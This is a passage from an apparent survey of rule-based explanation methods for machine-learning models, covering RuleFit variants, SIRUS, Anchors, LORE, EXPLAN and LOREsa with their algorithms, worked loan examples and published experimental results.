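One response is to keep fewer rules. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data (2019)*, a tutorial for one RuleFit package, recommends the simplest model that performs comparably to the best one. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles (2025)* presents a method that shortens rules while selecting them. With at most 25 rules, the method consistently predicted better than RuleFit, and its advantage grew with tree depth.

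The package xrf can instead split overlapping rules into ones that never apply together, which is called de-overlapping. For example, a 45-year-old who earns 45,000 satisfies both "age under 50 and income under 50,000" and "age under 60 and income over 40,000". De-overlapping replaces these two rules with four, and this person satisfies only one of them, so the reader can look up one weight instead of adding several.

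RDocumentation's *eXtreme RuleFit* demonstrates de-overlapping with a 2019 model that predicts from capital gains alone whether someone earns over 50,000 dollars. Before de-overlapping, the reader has to add at least seven weights for any value. Afterwards, the reader needs only one lookup and can easily see an odd drop: the weights imply that the predicted probability falls from about 80% to 7% as capital gains pass 3,120 dollars. The original model has a similar drop, but it is hard to spot among 16 overlapping rules. With more features, de-overlapping produces more boxes with longer conditions, which can make a large model harder to read. It is still off by default, according to the package's manual, *eXtreme RuleFit* (Holub, 2025).

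HorseRule changes the penalty. The lasso shrinks all weights, including those of the terms that matter most. Nalenz and Villani replace it with a horseshoe prior, an assumption about the weights that pulls most of them very close to zero but leaves large ones nearly untouched. They also shrink long and unusual rules more, using the factor

A = (2 · min(s, 1 − s))^μ / length^η

where a smaller A means more shrinkage, and μ = 1 and η = 2 by default. A rule with one condition that covers half the data has A = 1, while a rule with three conditions that covers a tenth of it has A = 0.2/9, or about 0.02. Linear terms always have A = 1, which favours them over most rules. In a 2017 simulation with a purely linear outcome and 1,000 examples, the five true slopes added up to 11. RuleFit's estimates were off by a total of 1.05, and HorseRule's by 0.28. HorseRule therefore gives more trustworthy slopes,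 but as its Boston rules show, it doesn't prevent overlap. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data (2025)* combines models of this family with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, so that readers depend less on the individual rules.

### SIRUS: fewer cut-points, steadier rules

Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) made stability the priority in *SIRUS*. Their method grows a random forest in which each continuous feature can be split only at its deciles, the nine values that divide the data into ten equal parts. It then keeps the rules that appear most often across the trees. Without the restriction to deciles, one tree might test for a temperature below 65.1 and another for one below 64.8, and the method would count these as unrelated rules.

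SIRUS next removes rules that are combinations of more frequent ones. For classification, it averages the outputs of the remaining rules, each of which gives one probability if its conditions hold and another if they don't. On data about Titanic passengers, for example, the first of seven rules gives a survival probability of 19% for men and 74% for everyone else. The 2020 version for continuous outcomes weights the rules but doesn't allow negative weights, which prevents cancelling pairs like the one in the Boston example.

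The table shows the 2020 results for that version. Stability is the average share of rules that two models have in common when fitted to different parts of the data. Error is the share of the outcome's variance that the model does not explain. RuleFit ran without linear terms. The last column compares an ordinary random forest with one restricted to deciles.

| Dataset | Rules: RuleFit / SIRUS | Stability: RuleFit / SIRUS | Error: RuleFit / SIRUS | Forest error: any cut-point / deciles |
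|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 21 / 11 | 0.22 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Mpg | 40 / 10 | 0.25 / 0.77 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Prostate | 14 / 9 | 0.32 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
| Housing | 54 / 6 | 0.19 / 0.82 | 0.16 / 0.30 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 25 / 12 | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Machine | 44 / 9 | 0.23 / 0.86 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Abalone | 58 / 8 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
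| Bones | 5 / 1 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

SIRUS produced much shorter and more stable lists on every dataset. Bénard and colleagues describe its accuracy as slightly below RuleFit's. That is fair for the diabetes and prostate data but not for the housing data, where its error is nearly double RuleFit's. With about 50 rules, the housing error falls to 0.20, but across the datasets, lists of that length are only about 50% stable.

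Using deciles as cut-points did little harm to accuracy on most of these datasets, though the forest's error rose from 0.13 to 0.24 on the computer hardware data ("Machine"). The harm would be greater in the two-feature loan example. With cut-points only at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the diagonal boundary cuts ten cells of the grid in half, and any combination of rules must give each cell a single label. Fidelity therefore cannot exceed 95%, however many rules the model contains.

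## How does Anchors find a rule for a single prediction?

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to fix a problem with LIME, their earlier method, which explains a prediction by fitting a weighted sum of features to the black box near the input. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight. Readers can't tell from the weight which other sentences it applies to, and in "not good" the word has the opposite effect. Anchors gives a rule instead, so readers only have to check whether a new sentence meets its conditions.

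### What counts as an anchor?

An anchor for an input x is a rule A that x satisfies and whose precision under the perturbation distribution, prec(A), is at least a target τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Nobody can calculate this precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so they estimate it from samples and require

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05. The true precision of a rule is a fixed number, so the probability here concerns the samples. δ is the accepted risk that lucky samples make a rule look precise enough when it isn't.

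A rule that includes every feature value of x has a precision of 1 but applies to almost no other instances. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet the precision requirement.

In *Nothing Else Matters*, the forerunner of Anchors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) looked for the rule with the fewest conditions that reaches the precision target. They treated length as a measure of the reader's effort and noted that longer rules naturally cover less. This objective and the 2018 one can still lead to different rules. In the two-feature loan example, suppose an applicant has income 0.97 and savings 0.6. The rule "income over 0.95" has a precision of 0.975 and covers 5% of applicants, while "income over 0.5 and savings over 0.5" has a precision of 1 and covers 25%. The first rule is better under the 2016 objective because it is shorter, but the second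 is better under the 2018 objective.

### Growing the rule

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so Anchors can't try them all. The simplest version of the search starts with the empty rule. In each round, it tries adding each condition that x satisfies to the current rule, and keeps the extended rule with the highest estimated precision. It stops when a rule meets the precision target.

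Suppose the applicant has income 0.9 and savings 0.6, and the available cut-points are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Six conditions hold: income over each of the three cut-points, savings over 0.25, savings over 0.5, and savings at most 0.75. The most precise is "income over 0.75", at 0.875, so the search keeps it. In the second round, adding either "savings over 0.25" or "savings over 0.5" raises precision to 1. The first rule covers 19% of applicants and the second 12.5%. The rule "income over 0.5 and savings over 0.5" is just as precise and covers more applicants than either, but the search can no longer reach it because it kept "income over 0.75" in the first round.

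Ribeiro and colleagues use beam search to avoid this problem. The algorithm keeps the B most precise candidates in each round (B = 10 in their experiments) instead of only one. Here it would keep all six conditions after the first round, find the broader rule in the second, and prefer it for its coverage. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the algorithm also drops any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor found so far. It stops when no candidates remain.

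### Estimating precision with few queries

Estimating every candidate's precision equally well would waste queries on clearly bad rules. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines ("arms"). Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the algorithm draws an altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the black box. The reward is 1 if the label matches that of x and 0 otherwise.

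They solve this problem with KL-LUCB, an algorithm from 2013. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, derived its guarantees using confidence intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is explained below. When the aim is to find a single best rule, KL-LUCB repeats three steps:

1. Find the rule with the highest measured precision.
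2. Among the others, find the one whose upper confidence bound is highest. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) describes this as the arm most likely to be mistaken for the best.
3. Sample both and update their bounds.

The algorithm stops sampling once no other candidate's upper bound is more than ε above the lower bound of the candidate with the highest estimated precision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1, or ten percentage points. For beam search, the algorithm separates the best B candidates from the rest, and samples the one with the lowest lower bound in the first group and the one with the highest upper bound in the second.

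Suppose a share p of n samples agreed with the prediction. The divergence between p and a possible true precision q is

d(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence d(p, q) is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The lower confidence bound is the smallest q for which n · d(p, q) ≤ β, and the upper bound is the largest. A larger β gives a wider interval. In Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon, β is ln(1/δ) when the algorithm checks a rule against the target and the beam holds only one candidate. With δ = 0.05, β is about 3.0.

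If 98 of 100 samples agree, the lower bound is 0.925, because 100 · d(0.98, 0.925) is about 3.0. The rule does not qualify under the 2018 definition because this bound is below 0.95. If agreement stays at 98%, the rule will qualify after a total of 247 samples. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, whose width does not depend on how close p is to 1. The standard Hoeffding bound for a single rule, p − √(β/2n), is only 0.858 after 100 samples and takes 1,665 samples to reach 0.95.

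A wider beam requires more samples per rule, because the algorithm checks more rules and a bad one is more likely to pass by chance. For a beam of B candidates and k available conditions, Alibi uses β = ln((1 + (B − 1)k)/δ). With B = 10 and k = 12, β is 7.7, and the same rule needs about 630 samples.

Alibi's test for accepting a rule is also looser than the paper's. A non-empty rule passes if its measured precision is at least 0.95 and the lower bound is above 0.90. The rule with 98 agreements would therefore pass after the first 100 samples if the beam held one candidate.

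### Where the altered inputs come from

For tabular data, Anchors combines parts of real rows. The sampler in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* picks random rows from the training data, then overwrites the features in the rule with values from other rows that satisfy the rule. To test the rule "age at most 25 and no job", it might take the row of a 50-year-old manager and replace the age and employment status with those of an unemployed 23-year-old.

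The two copied values come from the same person, so they are consistent with each other, as are the values the sampler left unchanged. But the copied values may be inconsistent with the unchanged ones, which is a milder form of TREPAN's problem with impossible combinations.

Such mismatches can change which rule Anchors returns. Take the earlier case in which every applicant's savings equal their income, so that the rule "income over 0.5, approve" has a precision of 1. The sampler, however, takes the income from one row and the savings from another, so it measures a precision of 0.75. Anchors would reject the rule and add a condition on savings that no real applicant needs. (The definition refers to the distribution of inputs given the rule, but the sampler only reproduces this distribution if the features in the rule are independent of the others.)

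Long rules are also a problem because few rows satisfy them. If the sampler needs more rows than that, Seldon's code builds the rest by combining values from rows that satisfy only some of the conditions. If no training row has a value in the interval the rule requires for a feature, the code prints a warning and draws that feature from its whole range, so some samples violate the rule being tested.

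### Precision and coverage in the 2018 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three tabular datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars (Adult), whether a released prisoner is rearrested (recidivism) and whether a loan goes bad (lending). For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a collection of 400 boosted trees and a neural network. They produced an anchor for every validation input and simulated a user who applies each anchor to the test inputs that satisfy it and makes no prediction for the others.

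The researchers simulated two kinds of LIME user to compare with Anchors. A naive user applies each explanation to every test input. A tuned user makes a prediction only when the LIME formula gives a probability above a threshold, which the researchers chose so that average precision matched that of Anchors.

| Dataset | Model | Precision: Anchors | Precision: naive LIME user | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: tuned LIME user |
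|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Recidivism | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
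| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The precision figures are averages over many anchors, and two of the nine are slightly below the 95% target. They are still informative because Ribeiro and colleagues balanced the classes in these datasets, so the empty rule would be right only about half the time.

Coverage is much less impressive. For the neural network on the recidivism data, an average anchor applies to about one person in 90. Coverage is highest on the lending data, probably because one feature is often enough to determine the prediction. For example, the boosted trees predict a bad loan when the credit score is at most 649. The tuned LIME user covers more than Anchors in five of the nine rows, but no real user could match this because the researchers needed the test data to choose the thresholds, which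 ranged from 67% to 91%.

One anchor for the boosted trees on the recidivism data predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

A single anchor reveals little about the model as a whole, so the method also selects sets of anchors that together cover as many validation inputs as possible. It first picks the anchor with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. This objective is submodular, meaning that an anchor adds less coverage when the set already contains more anchors. For such objectives, the greedy choice is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. On the recidivism data, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half the inputs for the boosted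 trees, compared with 4.8% for an average anchor. In the 2016 experiments, two well-chosen anchors covered 65% of the Adult data and 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions.

### The user study

The 2018 paper also reports a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each student worked with both the Adult and the recidivism data, using anchors for one and LIME for the other. They first browsed ten predictions without explanations and tried to predict the model's label for ten new inputs. They did the same after seeing one explanation, and again after two. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict a label only if they were very confident. The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two images, with 20 questions before and 20 after the explanations.

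Each cell in the table gives precision, perceived coverage and seconds per prediction. Perceived coverage is the share of inputs for which the students committed to a prediction, and precision is the share of those predictions that were correct.

| Explanations seen | Adult | Recidivism | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% / 79.6% / 29.8 | 83.1% / 63.5% / 35.7 | 61.5% / 39.8% / 18.7 | 68.4% / 30.8% / 13.9 |
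| One LIME | 68.3% / 89.2% / 28.5 | 98.1% / 55.4% / 24.6 | 57.5% / 71.5% / 8.6 | 76.3% / 54.2% / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0% / 43.1% / 13.0 | 97.8% / 24.6% / 14.4 | 93.0% / 31.9% / 5.4 | 98.9% / 27.3% / 3.7 |
| Two LIME | 89.9% / 78.5% / 37.8 | 72.9% / 63.1% / 24.4 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4% / 62.3% / 10.5 | 95.8% / 45.4% / 19.2 | – | – |

Students with anchors were faster in all six comparisons, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. Their precision was above 90% except on the Adult data, where a second anchor raised perceived coverage from 43% to 62% but lowered precision from 100% to 87%. Students who saw two LIME explanations did slightly better there, making predictions for 79% of the inputs with 90% precision, but they took more than three times as long. On the recidivism data, one LIME explanation matched the precision of one anchor with more than twice the perceived coverage.

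The fall in precision may mean that students applied the rules to inputs they didn't cover. An average anchor for the Adult data covers around 10% of inputs, so unless the study used unusually broad ones, the students must have made predictions for many inputs that no rule covered. They had also seen the model's predictions for several people by then, and may have generalised from those.

A study this small can detect only large differences. Only 13 students used anchors on the Adult data, and each made ten predictions per round. After seeing one anchor, they committed to 56 predictions and got all of them right. Even if we treat these as independent, a true precision of 95% would produce a perfect score about one time in 18. The lower score after two anchors comes from roughly ten mistakes in 81 predictions, and two or three confused students could account for most of them. The differences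 in speed are more convincing because they are in the same direction throughout. But students of machine learning are used to reading rules and weights, so the study provides little evidence about how loan applicants or judges would cope.

### Long, conflicting and unrealistic anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that anchors can become long and narrow near the decision boundary. Their example is a married man from the Adult data, aged between 29 and 37, with a high-school education and a blue-collar job. The model gives him a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000. His anchor has nine conditions, covering his country, capital losses, race, relationship, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation, and leaves out only three of his twelve features. Almost any change to those nine could flip the prediction, so he learns little from the rule except that his case was close. Ribeiro and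 colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful here, because it at least shows which features pushed the prediction up or down.

A prediction close to the boundary doesn't always have a narrow anchor. A loan applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.45 barely qualifies, but the rule "income over 0.58 and savings over 0.42" has a precision of 1 and covers 24% of applicants. The man's anchor is long because many features each contribute a little to his score, and the rule has to fix most of them to keep the score above the boundary.

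In principle, Anchors can always fall back on a rule that fixes every feature at the input's value. Software that first divides continuous features into intervals cannot guarantee a precise enough rule, because the classifier's decision boundary may pass through even the smallest box those intervals can form. If no rule is precise enough, Alibi issues a warning and returns the most precise one it found.

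Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each anchor has high precision, and they suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision target if it happens. The precision target does limit the overlap. The black box can agree with only one of two opposite predictions, so every input in the overlap is a mistake for one of the rules. If both rules have a precision of at least 95% under the same distribution, then

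overlap ≤ 0.05 × (coverage of the first rule + coverage of the second rule)

Two rules with opposite predictions that each cover 10% of inputs can overlap on at most 1% of all inputs. But a rule that covers 1% of inputs can lie entirely inside an opposite rule that covers 20%. Everyone who receives the narrow rule as an explanation then also satisfies the broad one, which gives the wrong prediction for all of them.

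The third limitation is that the altered inputs can be unrealistic. For images, Anchors keeps the segments in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. In one example, an image classifier still recognised a beagle with over 90% confidence when the dog's features appeared underwater or on a human body. This shows that the classifier doesn't need a realistic setting to recognise the breed, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution against comparing such explanations across images.

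### Making Anchors faster

The explanations in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes each. Large language models are much slower to query, and Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that a single explanation can take hours in some settings. To save time, their method stores a rule whenever it explains an input from scratch. It takes this rule from partway through the search, when precision has reached about 80% and coverage is still high. For a similar new input, it starts from the stored rule instead of the empty one.

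The stored rule may not fit the new input, so the method first replaces each condition with the closest match in that input. If the stored rule requires the word "best" and the new review contains "nice", the new rule requires "nice". The method then adds conditions until precision reaches 95%. For tabular data, it measures closeness as the difference between two numbers, so it could in principle replace a condition on age with one on weekly working hours. To limit the effect of poor matches, it removes conditions that contribute little before it continues the search.

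The savings were largest for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that classified film reviews. The average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds, and the number of samples fell by 87%. The rules became slightly worse, with average length rising from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and coverage falling from 10% to 9%. For models that predict income from tabular data, the method was about twice as fast, but ordinary Anchors already took less than nine seconds on average.

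Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 for both methods, compared with 0.05 in the 2018 paper. The formal definition then requires a rule to meet the precision target with a probability of only 40%. The two methods had nearly the same measured precision, so the comparison between them is still fair.

### What the theory of text anchors shows

Even when an anchor meets its target, it may leave out something the black box needs. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) show this for text classifiers by analysing the default version of the public code. This version returns to the 2016 objective of finding the shortest anchor, because measuring coverage requires a collection of texts, which is not always available. It also alters texts more crudely, replacing each word outside the anchor half the time with a meaningless placeholder rather than with a similar word, as the 2018 paper describes.

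Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words, as it should. Now suppose the review contains "very" m times. If the anchor is just "good", an altered review keeps at least one "very" with probability

1 − (1/2)^m

This is 93.75% for m = 4 and 96.9% for m = 5. With a target of 95%, the fifth "very" makes "good" enough of an anchor by itself, so "very" drops out of the explanation. The classifier still requires "very", but the altered reviews almost never lack it. Lopardo and colleagues observed the same switch when they ran the actual software 100 times for each case.

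The Anchors software sometimes makes the opposite mistake and includes a word that the classifier ignores completely. An idealised version that tries every rule and uses each rule's exact precision never includes such a word.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. They showed that the idealised version of Anchors approximately adds words in decreasing order of weight multiplied by rarity until precision reaches the target. To test this on the actual software, they compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets. The average overlap on three collections of reviews was between 0.32 and 0.69, and it rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 75%.

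The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many short anchors meet the target, and the software picks among them more or less at random. Neural networks showed a similar pattern when the researchers replaced the weights with the network's sensitivity to each word. When a classifier is very confident, a word can therefore be missing from the anchor simply because the software picked another.

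## How do LORE's local trees explain a prediction?

Unlike Anchors, LORE builds a model of how the black box behaves near the input x. It generates about a thousand inputs similar to x, labels them with the black box, and trains a small decision tree on them. The path that x follows through this tree is the explanation, called the factual rule. The other paths supply counterfactual rules, which Anchors doesn't offer.

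### Breeding the neighbours

LORE creates these neighbours with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with 500 copies of x and repeats four steps ten times:

1. Select the inputs with the highest fitness, a number defined below.
2. Pick pairs of inputs and swap their values on two random features (crossover).
3. Replace some feature values with random ones from that feature's distribution in the data (mutation).
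4. Query the black box about the new inputs and calculate their fitness.

LORE runs this search twice, once for inputs with the same label as x and once for inputs with the other label. If b(z) is the black box's label for an input z, and d(x, z) is a distance between 0 and 1, the two fitness functions are

same label: f(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

other label: f(z) = I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

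where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An input gains one point for the desired label and up to one point for being close to x, and loses a point if it is x itself. In the second search, x scores 0, a very close neighbour with the same label scores almost 1, and a very close neighbour with the other label scores almost 2. The search therefore favours inputs just across the decision boundary from x.

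The distance between two inputs combines the share of categorical features that differ with a normalised Euclidean distance for the continuous features. Guidotti and colleagues tried other distances on one dataset and found little difference. Mutation draws each feature separately, so LORE, like TREPAN, can produce impossible combinations of values.

### Reading the tree

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and whose loan application the black box refuses. In the local tree, the clerk's path gives the factual rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse". Four other paths end in approval:

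| Path to approval | Conditions the clerk fails | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | Income | 1 |
| Age over 17 and at most 25, other job | Job | 1 |
| Age over 25, income at most 1,500, other job | Age, job | 2 |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | Age, income | 2 |

LORE returns the paths with the fewest failed conditions, here the top two, as counterfactual rules. For each rule, it also constructs an example by changing the failed values as little as possible, such as the same clerk with an income just over 900. LORE counts failed conditions without measuring how large a change each one requires, so a path that required an income over 90,000 would have ranked equally high.

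A counterfactual rule describes the tree, and the black box's prediction may differ. In the 2018 experiments, only 59% of the examples that satisfied such rules got the same label from the black box as from the tree. A clerk who raises their income to 901 because of such a rule could easily be refused again.

### Where the cut-points fall

Anchors needs continuous features divided into intervals before its search starts. LORE instead sets the cut-points while building its tree, by comparing the neighbours' labels, so the thresholds in the factual rule are not fixed in advance, as *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) points out. If the label near x changes at an income of 900 and there are neighbours close to 900 on both sides, the tree can cut there.

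The rule that a local tree gives depends on which neighbours the search generates. In the two-feature loan example, take an applicant with income 0.9 and savings 0.6, and suppose the search maximised both fitness functions perfectly, using straight-line distance. The approved neighbours would cluster around the applicant, and the refused ones around income 0.65 and savings 0.35, the closest point at which the classifier refuses. One condition is enough to separate the two groups, so a tree that splits halfway between them would produce either "income over 0.775, approve" or "savings over 0.475, approve".

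Both rules have perfect fidelity on the neighbours, but among all applicants the income rule has a precision of 89% and the savings rule only 74%. The counterfactuals are also wrong. The income tree predicts a refusal when income is just below 0.775, but the classifier approves this applicant until income falls to 0.4. Because income and savings separate the groups equally well, small chance differences in the search determine which one the explanation mentions.

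The real neighbours are presumably more spread out than this after ten generations, but neither fitness function rewards variety or draws neighbours with x's own label towards the boundary.

### The 2018 experiments

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets: Adult, German credit (1,000 borrowers) and COMPAS (over 10,000 defendants whose risk of reoffending a commercial system had scored). The black boxes were a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin.

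The table shows hit scores for LORE and LIME, with standard deviations. A hit means the local surrogate gives x the same label as the black box. After a miss, the explanation is for a label the black box did not give.

| Black box | German: LORE / LIME | COMPAS: LORE / LIME | Adult: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 ± 0.2 / 0.880 ± 0.3 | 0.941 ± 0.2 / 0.826 ± 0.4 | 0.901 ± 0.3 / 0.824 ± 0.4 |
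| Neural network | 0.980 ± 0.1 / 1.00 ± 0.0 | 0.987 ± 0.1 / 0.902 ± 0.3 | 0.918 ± 0.3 / 0.998 ± 0.1 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 ± 0.0 / 0.966 ± 0.1 | 0.997 ± 0.1 / 0.900 ± 0.3 | 0.985 ± 0.1 / 0.987 ± 0.1 |

LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons, even though LIME used its best-performing number of features between two and ten. But for the neural network on Adult, LORE missed on 8% of inputs, while LIME missed on almost none.

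Averaged over the black boxes, LORE's fidelity on its own neighbours was 0.992 ± 0.03 on COMPAS and 0.988 ± 0.07 on German credit. Local fidelity, which counts only the neighbours that the factual rule covers, was 0.937 ± 0.23 and 0.920 ± 0.26. The spreads in local fidelity are almost as large as possible for scores between 0 and 1 with these means, so nearly every rule must have scored close to 1 or close to 0. The scores near 0 probably come from cases where the tree mislabelled x itself.

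For comparison, Guidotti and colleagues fitted one global tree to all the test inputs. Its local fidelity was 0.857 on COMPAS and 0.824 on German credit. This tree is a weak baseline because on German credit it had only 200 inputs to learn from and, unlike TREPAN, no generated ones.

The LORE paper also compares the genetic search with simpler ways of finding neighbours. Combining the nearest real inputs with random ones gave an average fidelity of 0.904. Duplicating inputs from the rarer class until the labels were balanced raised it to 0.965, and the genetic search reached 0.993. Balancing alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement, and the balanced sample had a slightly higher hit score than LORE (0.968 against 0.962). The genetic search made more difference to the counterfactual examples, where the simpler methods were right at most half the time.

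LORE had similar precision to Anchors and higher coverage. Its rules also varied less over ten runs on the same input. For the support vector machine on German credit, the features in two rules overlapped by an average of 0.82 ± 0.16 for LORE and 0.32 ± 0.16 for Anchors, though on COMPAS the figures were 0.71 and 0.70. Even with an overlap of 0.82, the features often change from one run to the next.

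### EXPLAN and the test on real inputs

A later comparison in Rasouli and Yu's *EXPLAN* (2020) was less favourable to LORE. It used the same three datasets, with a neural network, a logistic regression and boosted trees as black boxes. LORE's fidelity on its own neighbours was again high, between 0.944 and 0.996. But on real inputs near x, the precision of LORE's rules was only 0.815 to 0.894, compared with 0.963 to 0.994 for Anchors.

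LORE's rules were also the shortest, with 1.8 conditions on average against 2.4 for Anchors, and they covered the most inputs. This fits the loan example, where one condition separates the neighbours perfectly but is too broad for real applicants. Rasouli and Yu found that LORE's neighbours differ from each other mainly in a few features. A tree fitted to such neighbours is unlikely to test the other features, even if the black box uses them.

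Their own method, EXPLAN, also fits a local tree but builds the neighbourhood from realistic data:

1. It samples 3,000 inputs from the distribution of the training data and fits a random forest that imitates the black box. If a sampled value differs from that of x but contributes about as much to the forest's predictions, EXPLAN replaces it with the value from x. This brings the sample closer to x.
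2. For each label, it repeatedly splits the samples into two clusters and keeps the one that contains x, as long as at least 250 samples remain.
3. It creates more inputs with the rarer label by interpolating between similar ones.
4. It fits a decision tree and reads off the path of x.

EXPLAN's precision on real inputs was between 0.895 and 0.966, higher than LORE's in all nine comparisons. Its rules were longer, at 3.1 conditions, but it took 2 seconds per explanation, compared with 5.5 for LORE. EXPLAN does not produce counterfactual rules.

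EXPLAN was also more stable than LORE in all nine comparisons over five runs, though sometimes only slightly. LORE was more stable than Anchors in only three of the nine, whereas in 2018 it had been more stable in every comparison. Whether LORE is more stable than Anchors therefore seems to depend on the black box and the settings.

### Five neighbourhoods instead of one

*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) introduces LOREsa, a version of LORE designed to vary less between runs. LOREsa generates five neighbourhoods of 1,000 inputs and fits a tree to each. A vote among five trees has no single path to read as a rule, so LOREsa merges them into one tree that preserves their joint predictions, then removes splits whose leaves all predict the same class. If the merged tree mislabels x, which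 happened in 0.4% of cases, LOREsa starts again.

LOREsa also lets users exclude changes that nobody can make. The 2022 version of the loan example replaces the job with sex, and one counterfactual rule for a refused man is that a woman of his age would get the loan. An auditor would want to know this, but the applicant can't act on it and can exclude it by requiring sex to stay the same. On Adult, such constraints reduced the average number of counterfactual rules from 2.9 to 1.8 and raised the number of required changes from 1.3 to 2.2. LOREsa also checks each counterfactual example against the black box and discards those that don't change the label, which addresses the most serious problem in the 2018 results.

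The table gives averages over the datasets and black boxes in the 2022 experiments. Both instability measures compare which features appear in the rules. One does this for x and the five real inputs closest to it, the other over five runs on x, and lower values are better for both. Coverage and precision are calculated on the generated neighbours. In the "pooled" variant, each of the five trees relabels its own neighbourhood, and LORE fits one new tree to all five relabelled neighbourhoods together.

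| Method | Coverage | Precision | Length | Instability: similar inputs | Instability: repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.284 ± 0.32 | 0.912 ± 0.21 | 4.95 ± 8.20 | 0.174 ± 0.29 | 0.651 ± 0.949 |
| LORE | 0.492 ± 0.27 | 0.993 ± 0.07 | 4.92 ± 3.69 | 0.123 ± 0.22 | 0.259 ± 0.847 |
| LOREsa | 0.742 ± 0.27 | 0.772 ± 0.26 | 3.99 ± 3.93 | 0.073 ± 0.07 | 0.107 ± 0.081 |
| Pooled variant | 0.485 ± 0.26 | 0.998 ± 0.02 | 5.11 ± 4.29 | 0.083 ± 0.08 | 0.107 ± 0.066 |

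LOREsa reduced instability between runs by more than half, but precision fell from 99% to 77%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because coverage rose from 49% to 74%. If half the neighbours have the same label as x, a rule that covers 74% of the neighbours can be correct for at most 67% of those it covers. LORE's 49% coverage at 99% precision was already close to the best possible combination.

The pooled variant was as stable between runs as LOREsa and kept its precision at 99.8%, so the stability comes from the extra neighbourhoods, and the merging step seems to cause the loss of precision. Guidotti and colleagues still prefer the merged tree because its rules are shorter and it has the highest harmonic mean of coverage and precision (0.69, against 0.66 for LORE and 0.62 for the pooled variant). The pooled variant looks like the better choice for someone who has to rely on a single explanation.

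LOREsa's fitness functions also differ from the original ones. They compare the black box's probabilities instead of its labels, and the search now minimises

same label: d(x, z) + l(x, z)

other label: d(x, z) + 1 − l(x, z)

where l is the cosine distance between the two sets of class probabilities, and x itself is not allowed. The original functions jumped by a full point at the decision boundary, while these change gradually. If x has a probability of 0.9 for its class, l is 0.22 for a neighbour right at the boundary and 0.78 for one with a probability of 0.1. The search may therefore go well past the boundary, or stay on the near side if crossing requires too large a change.

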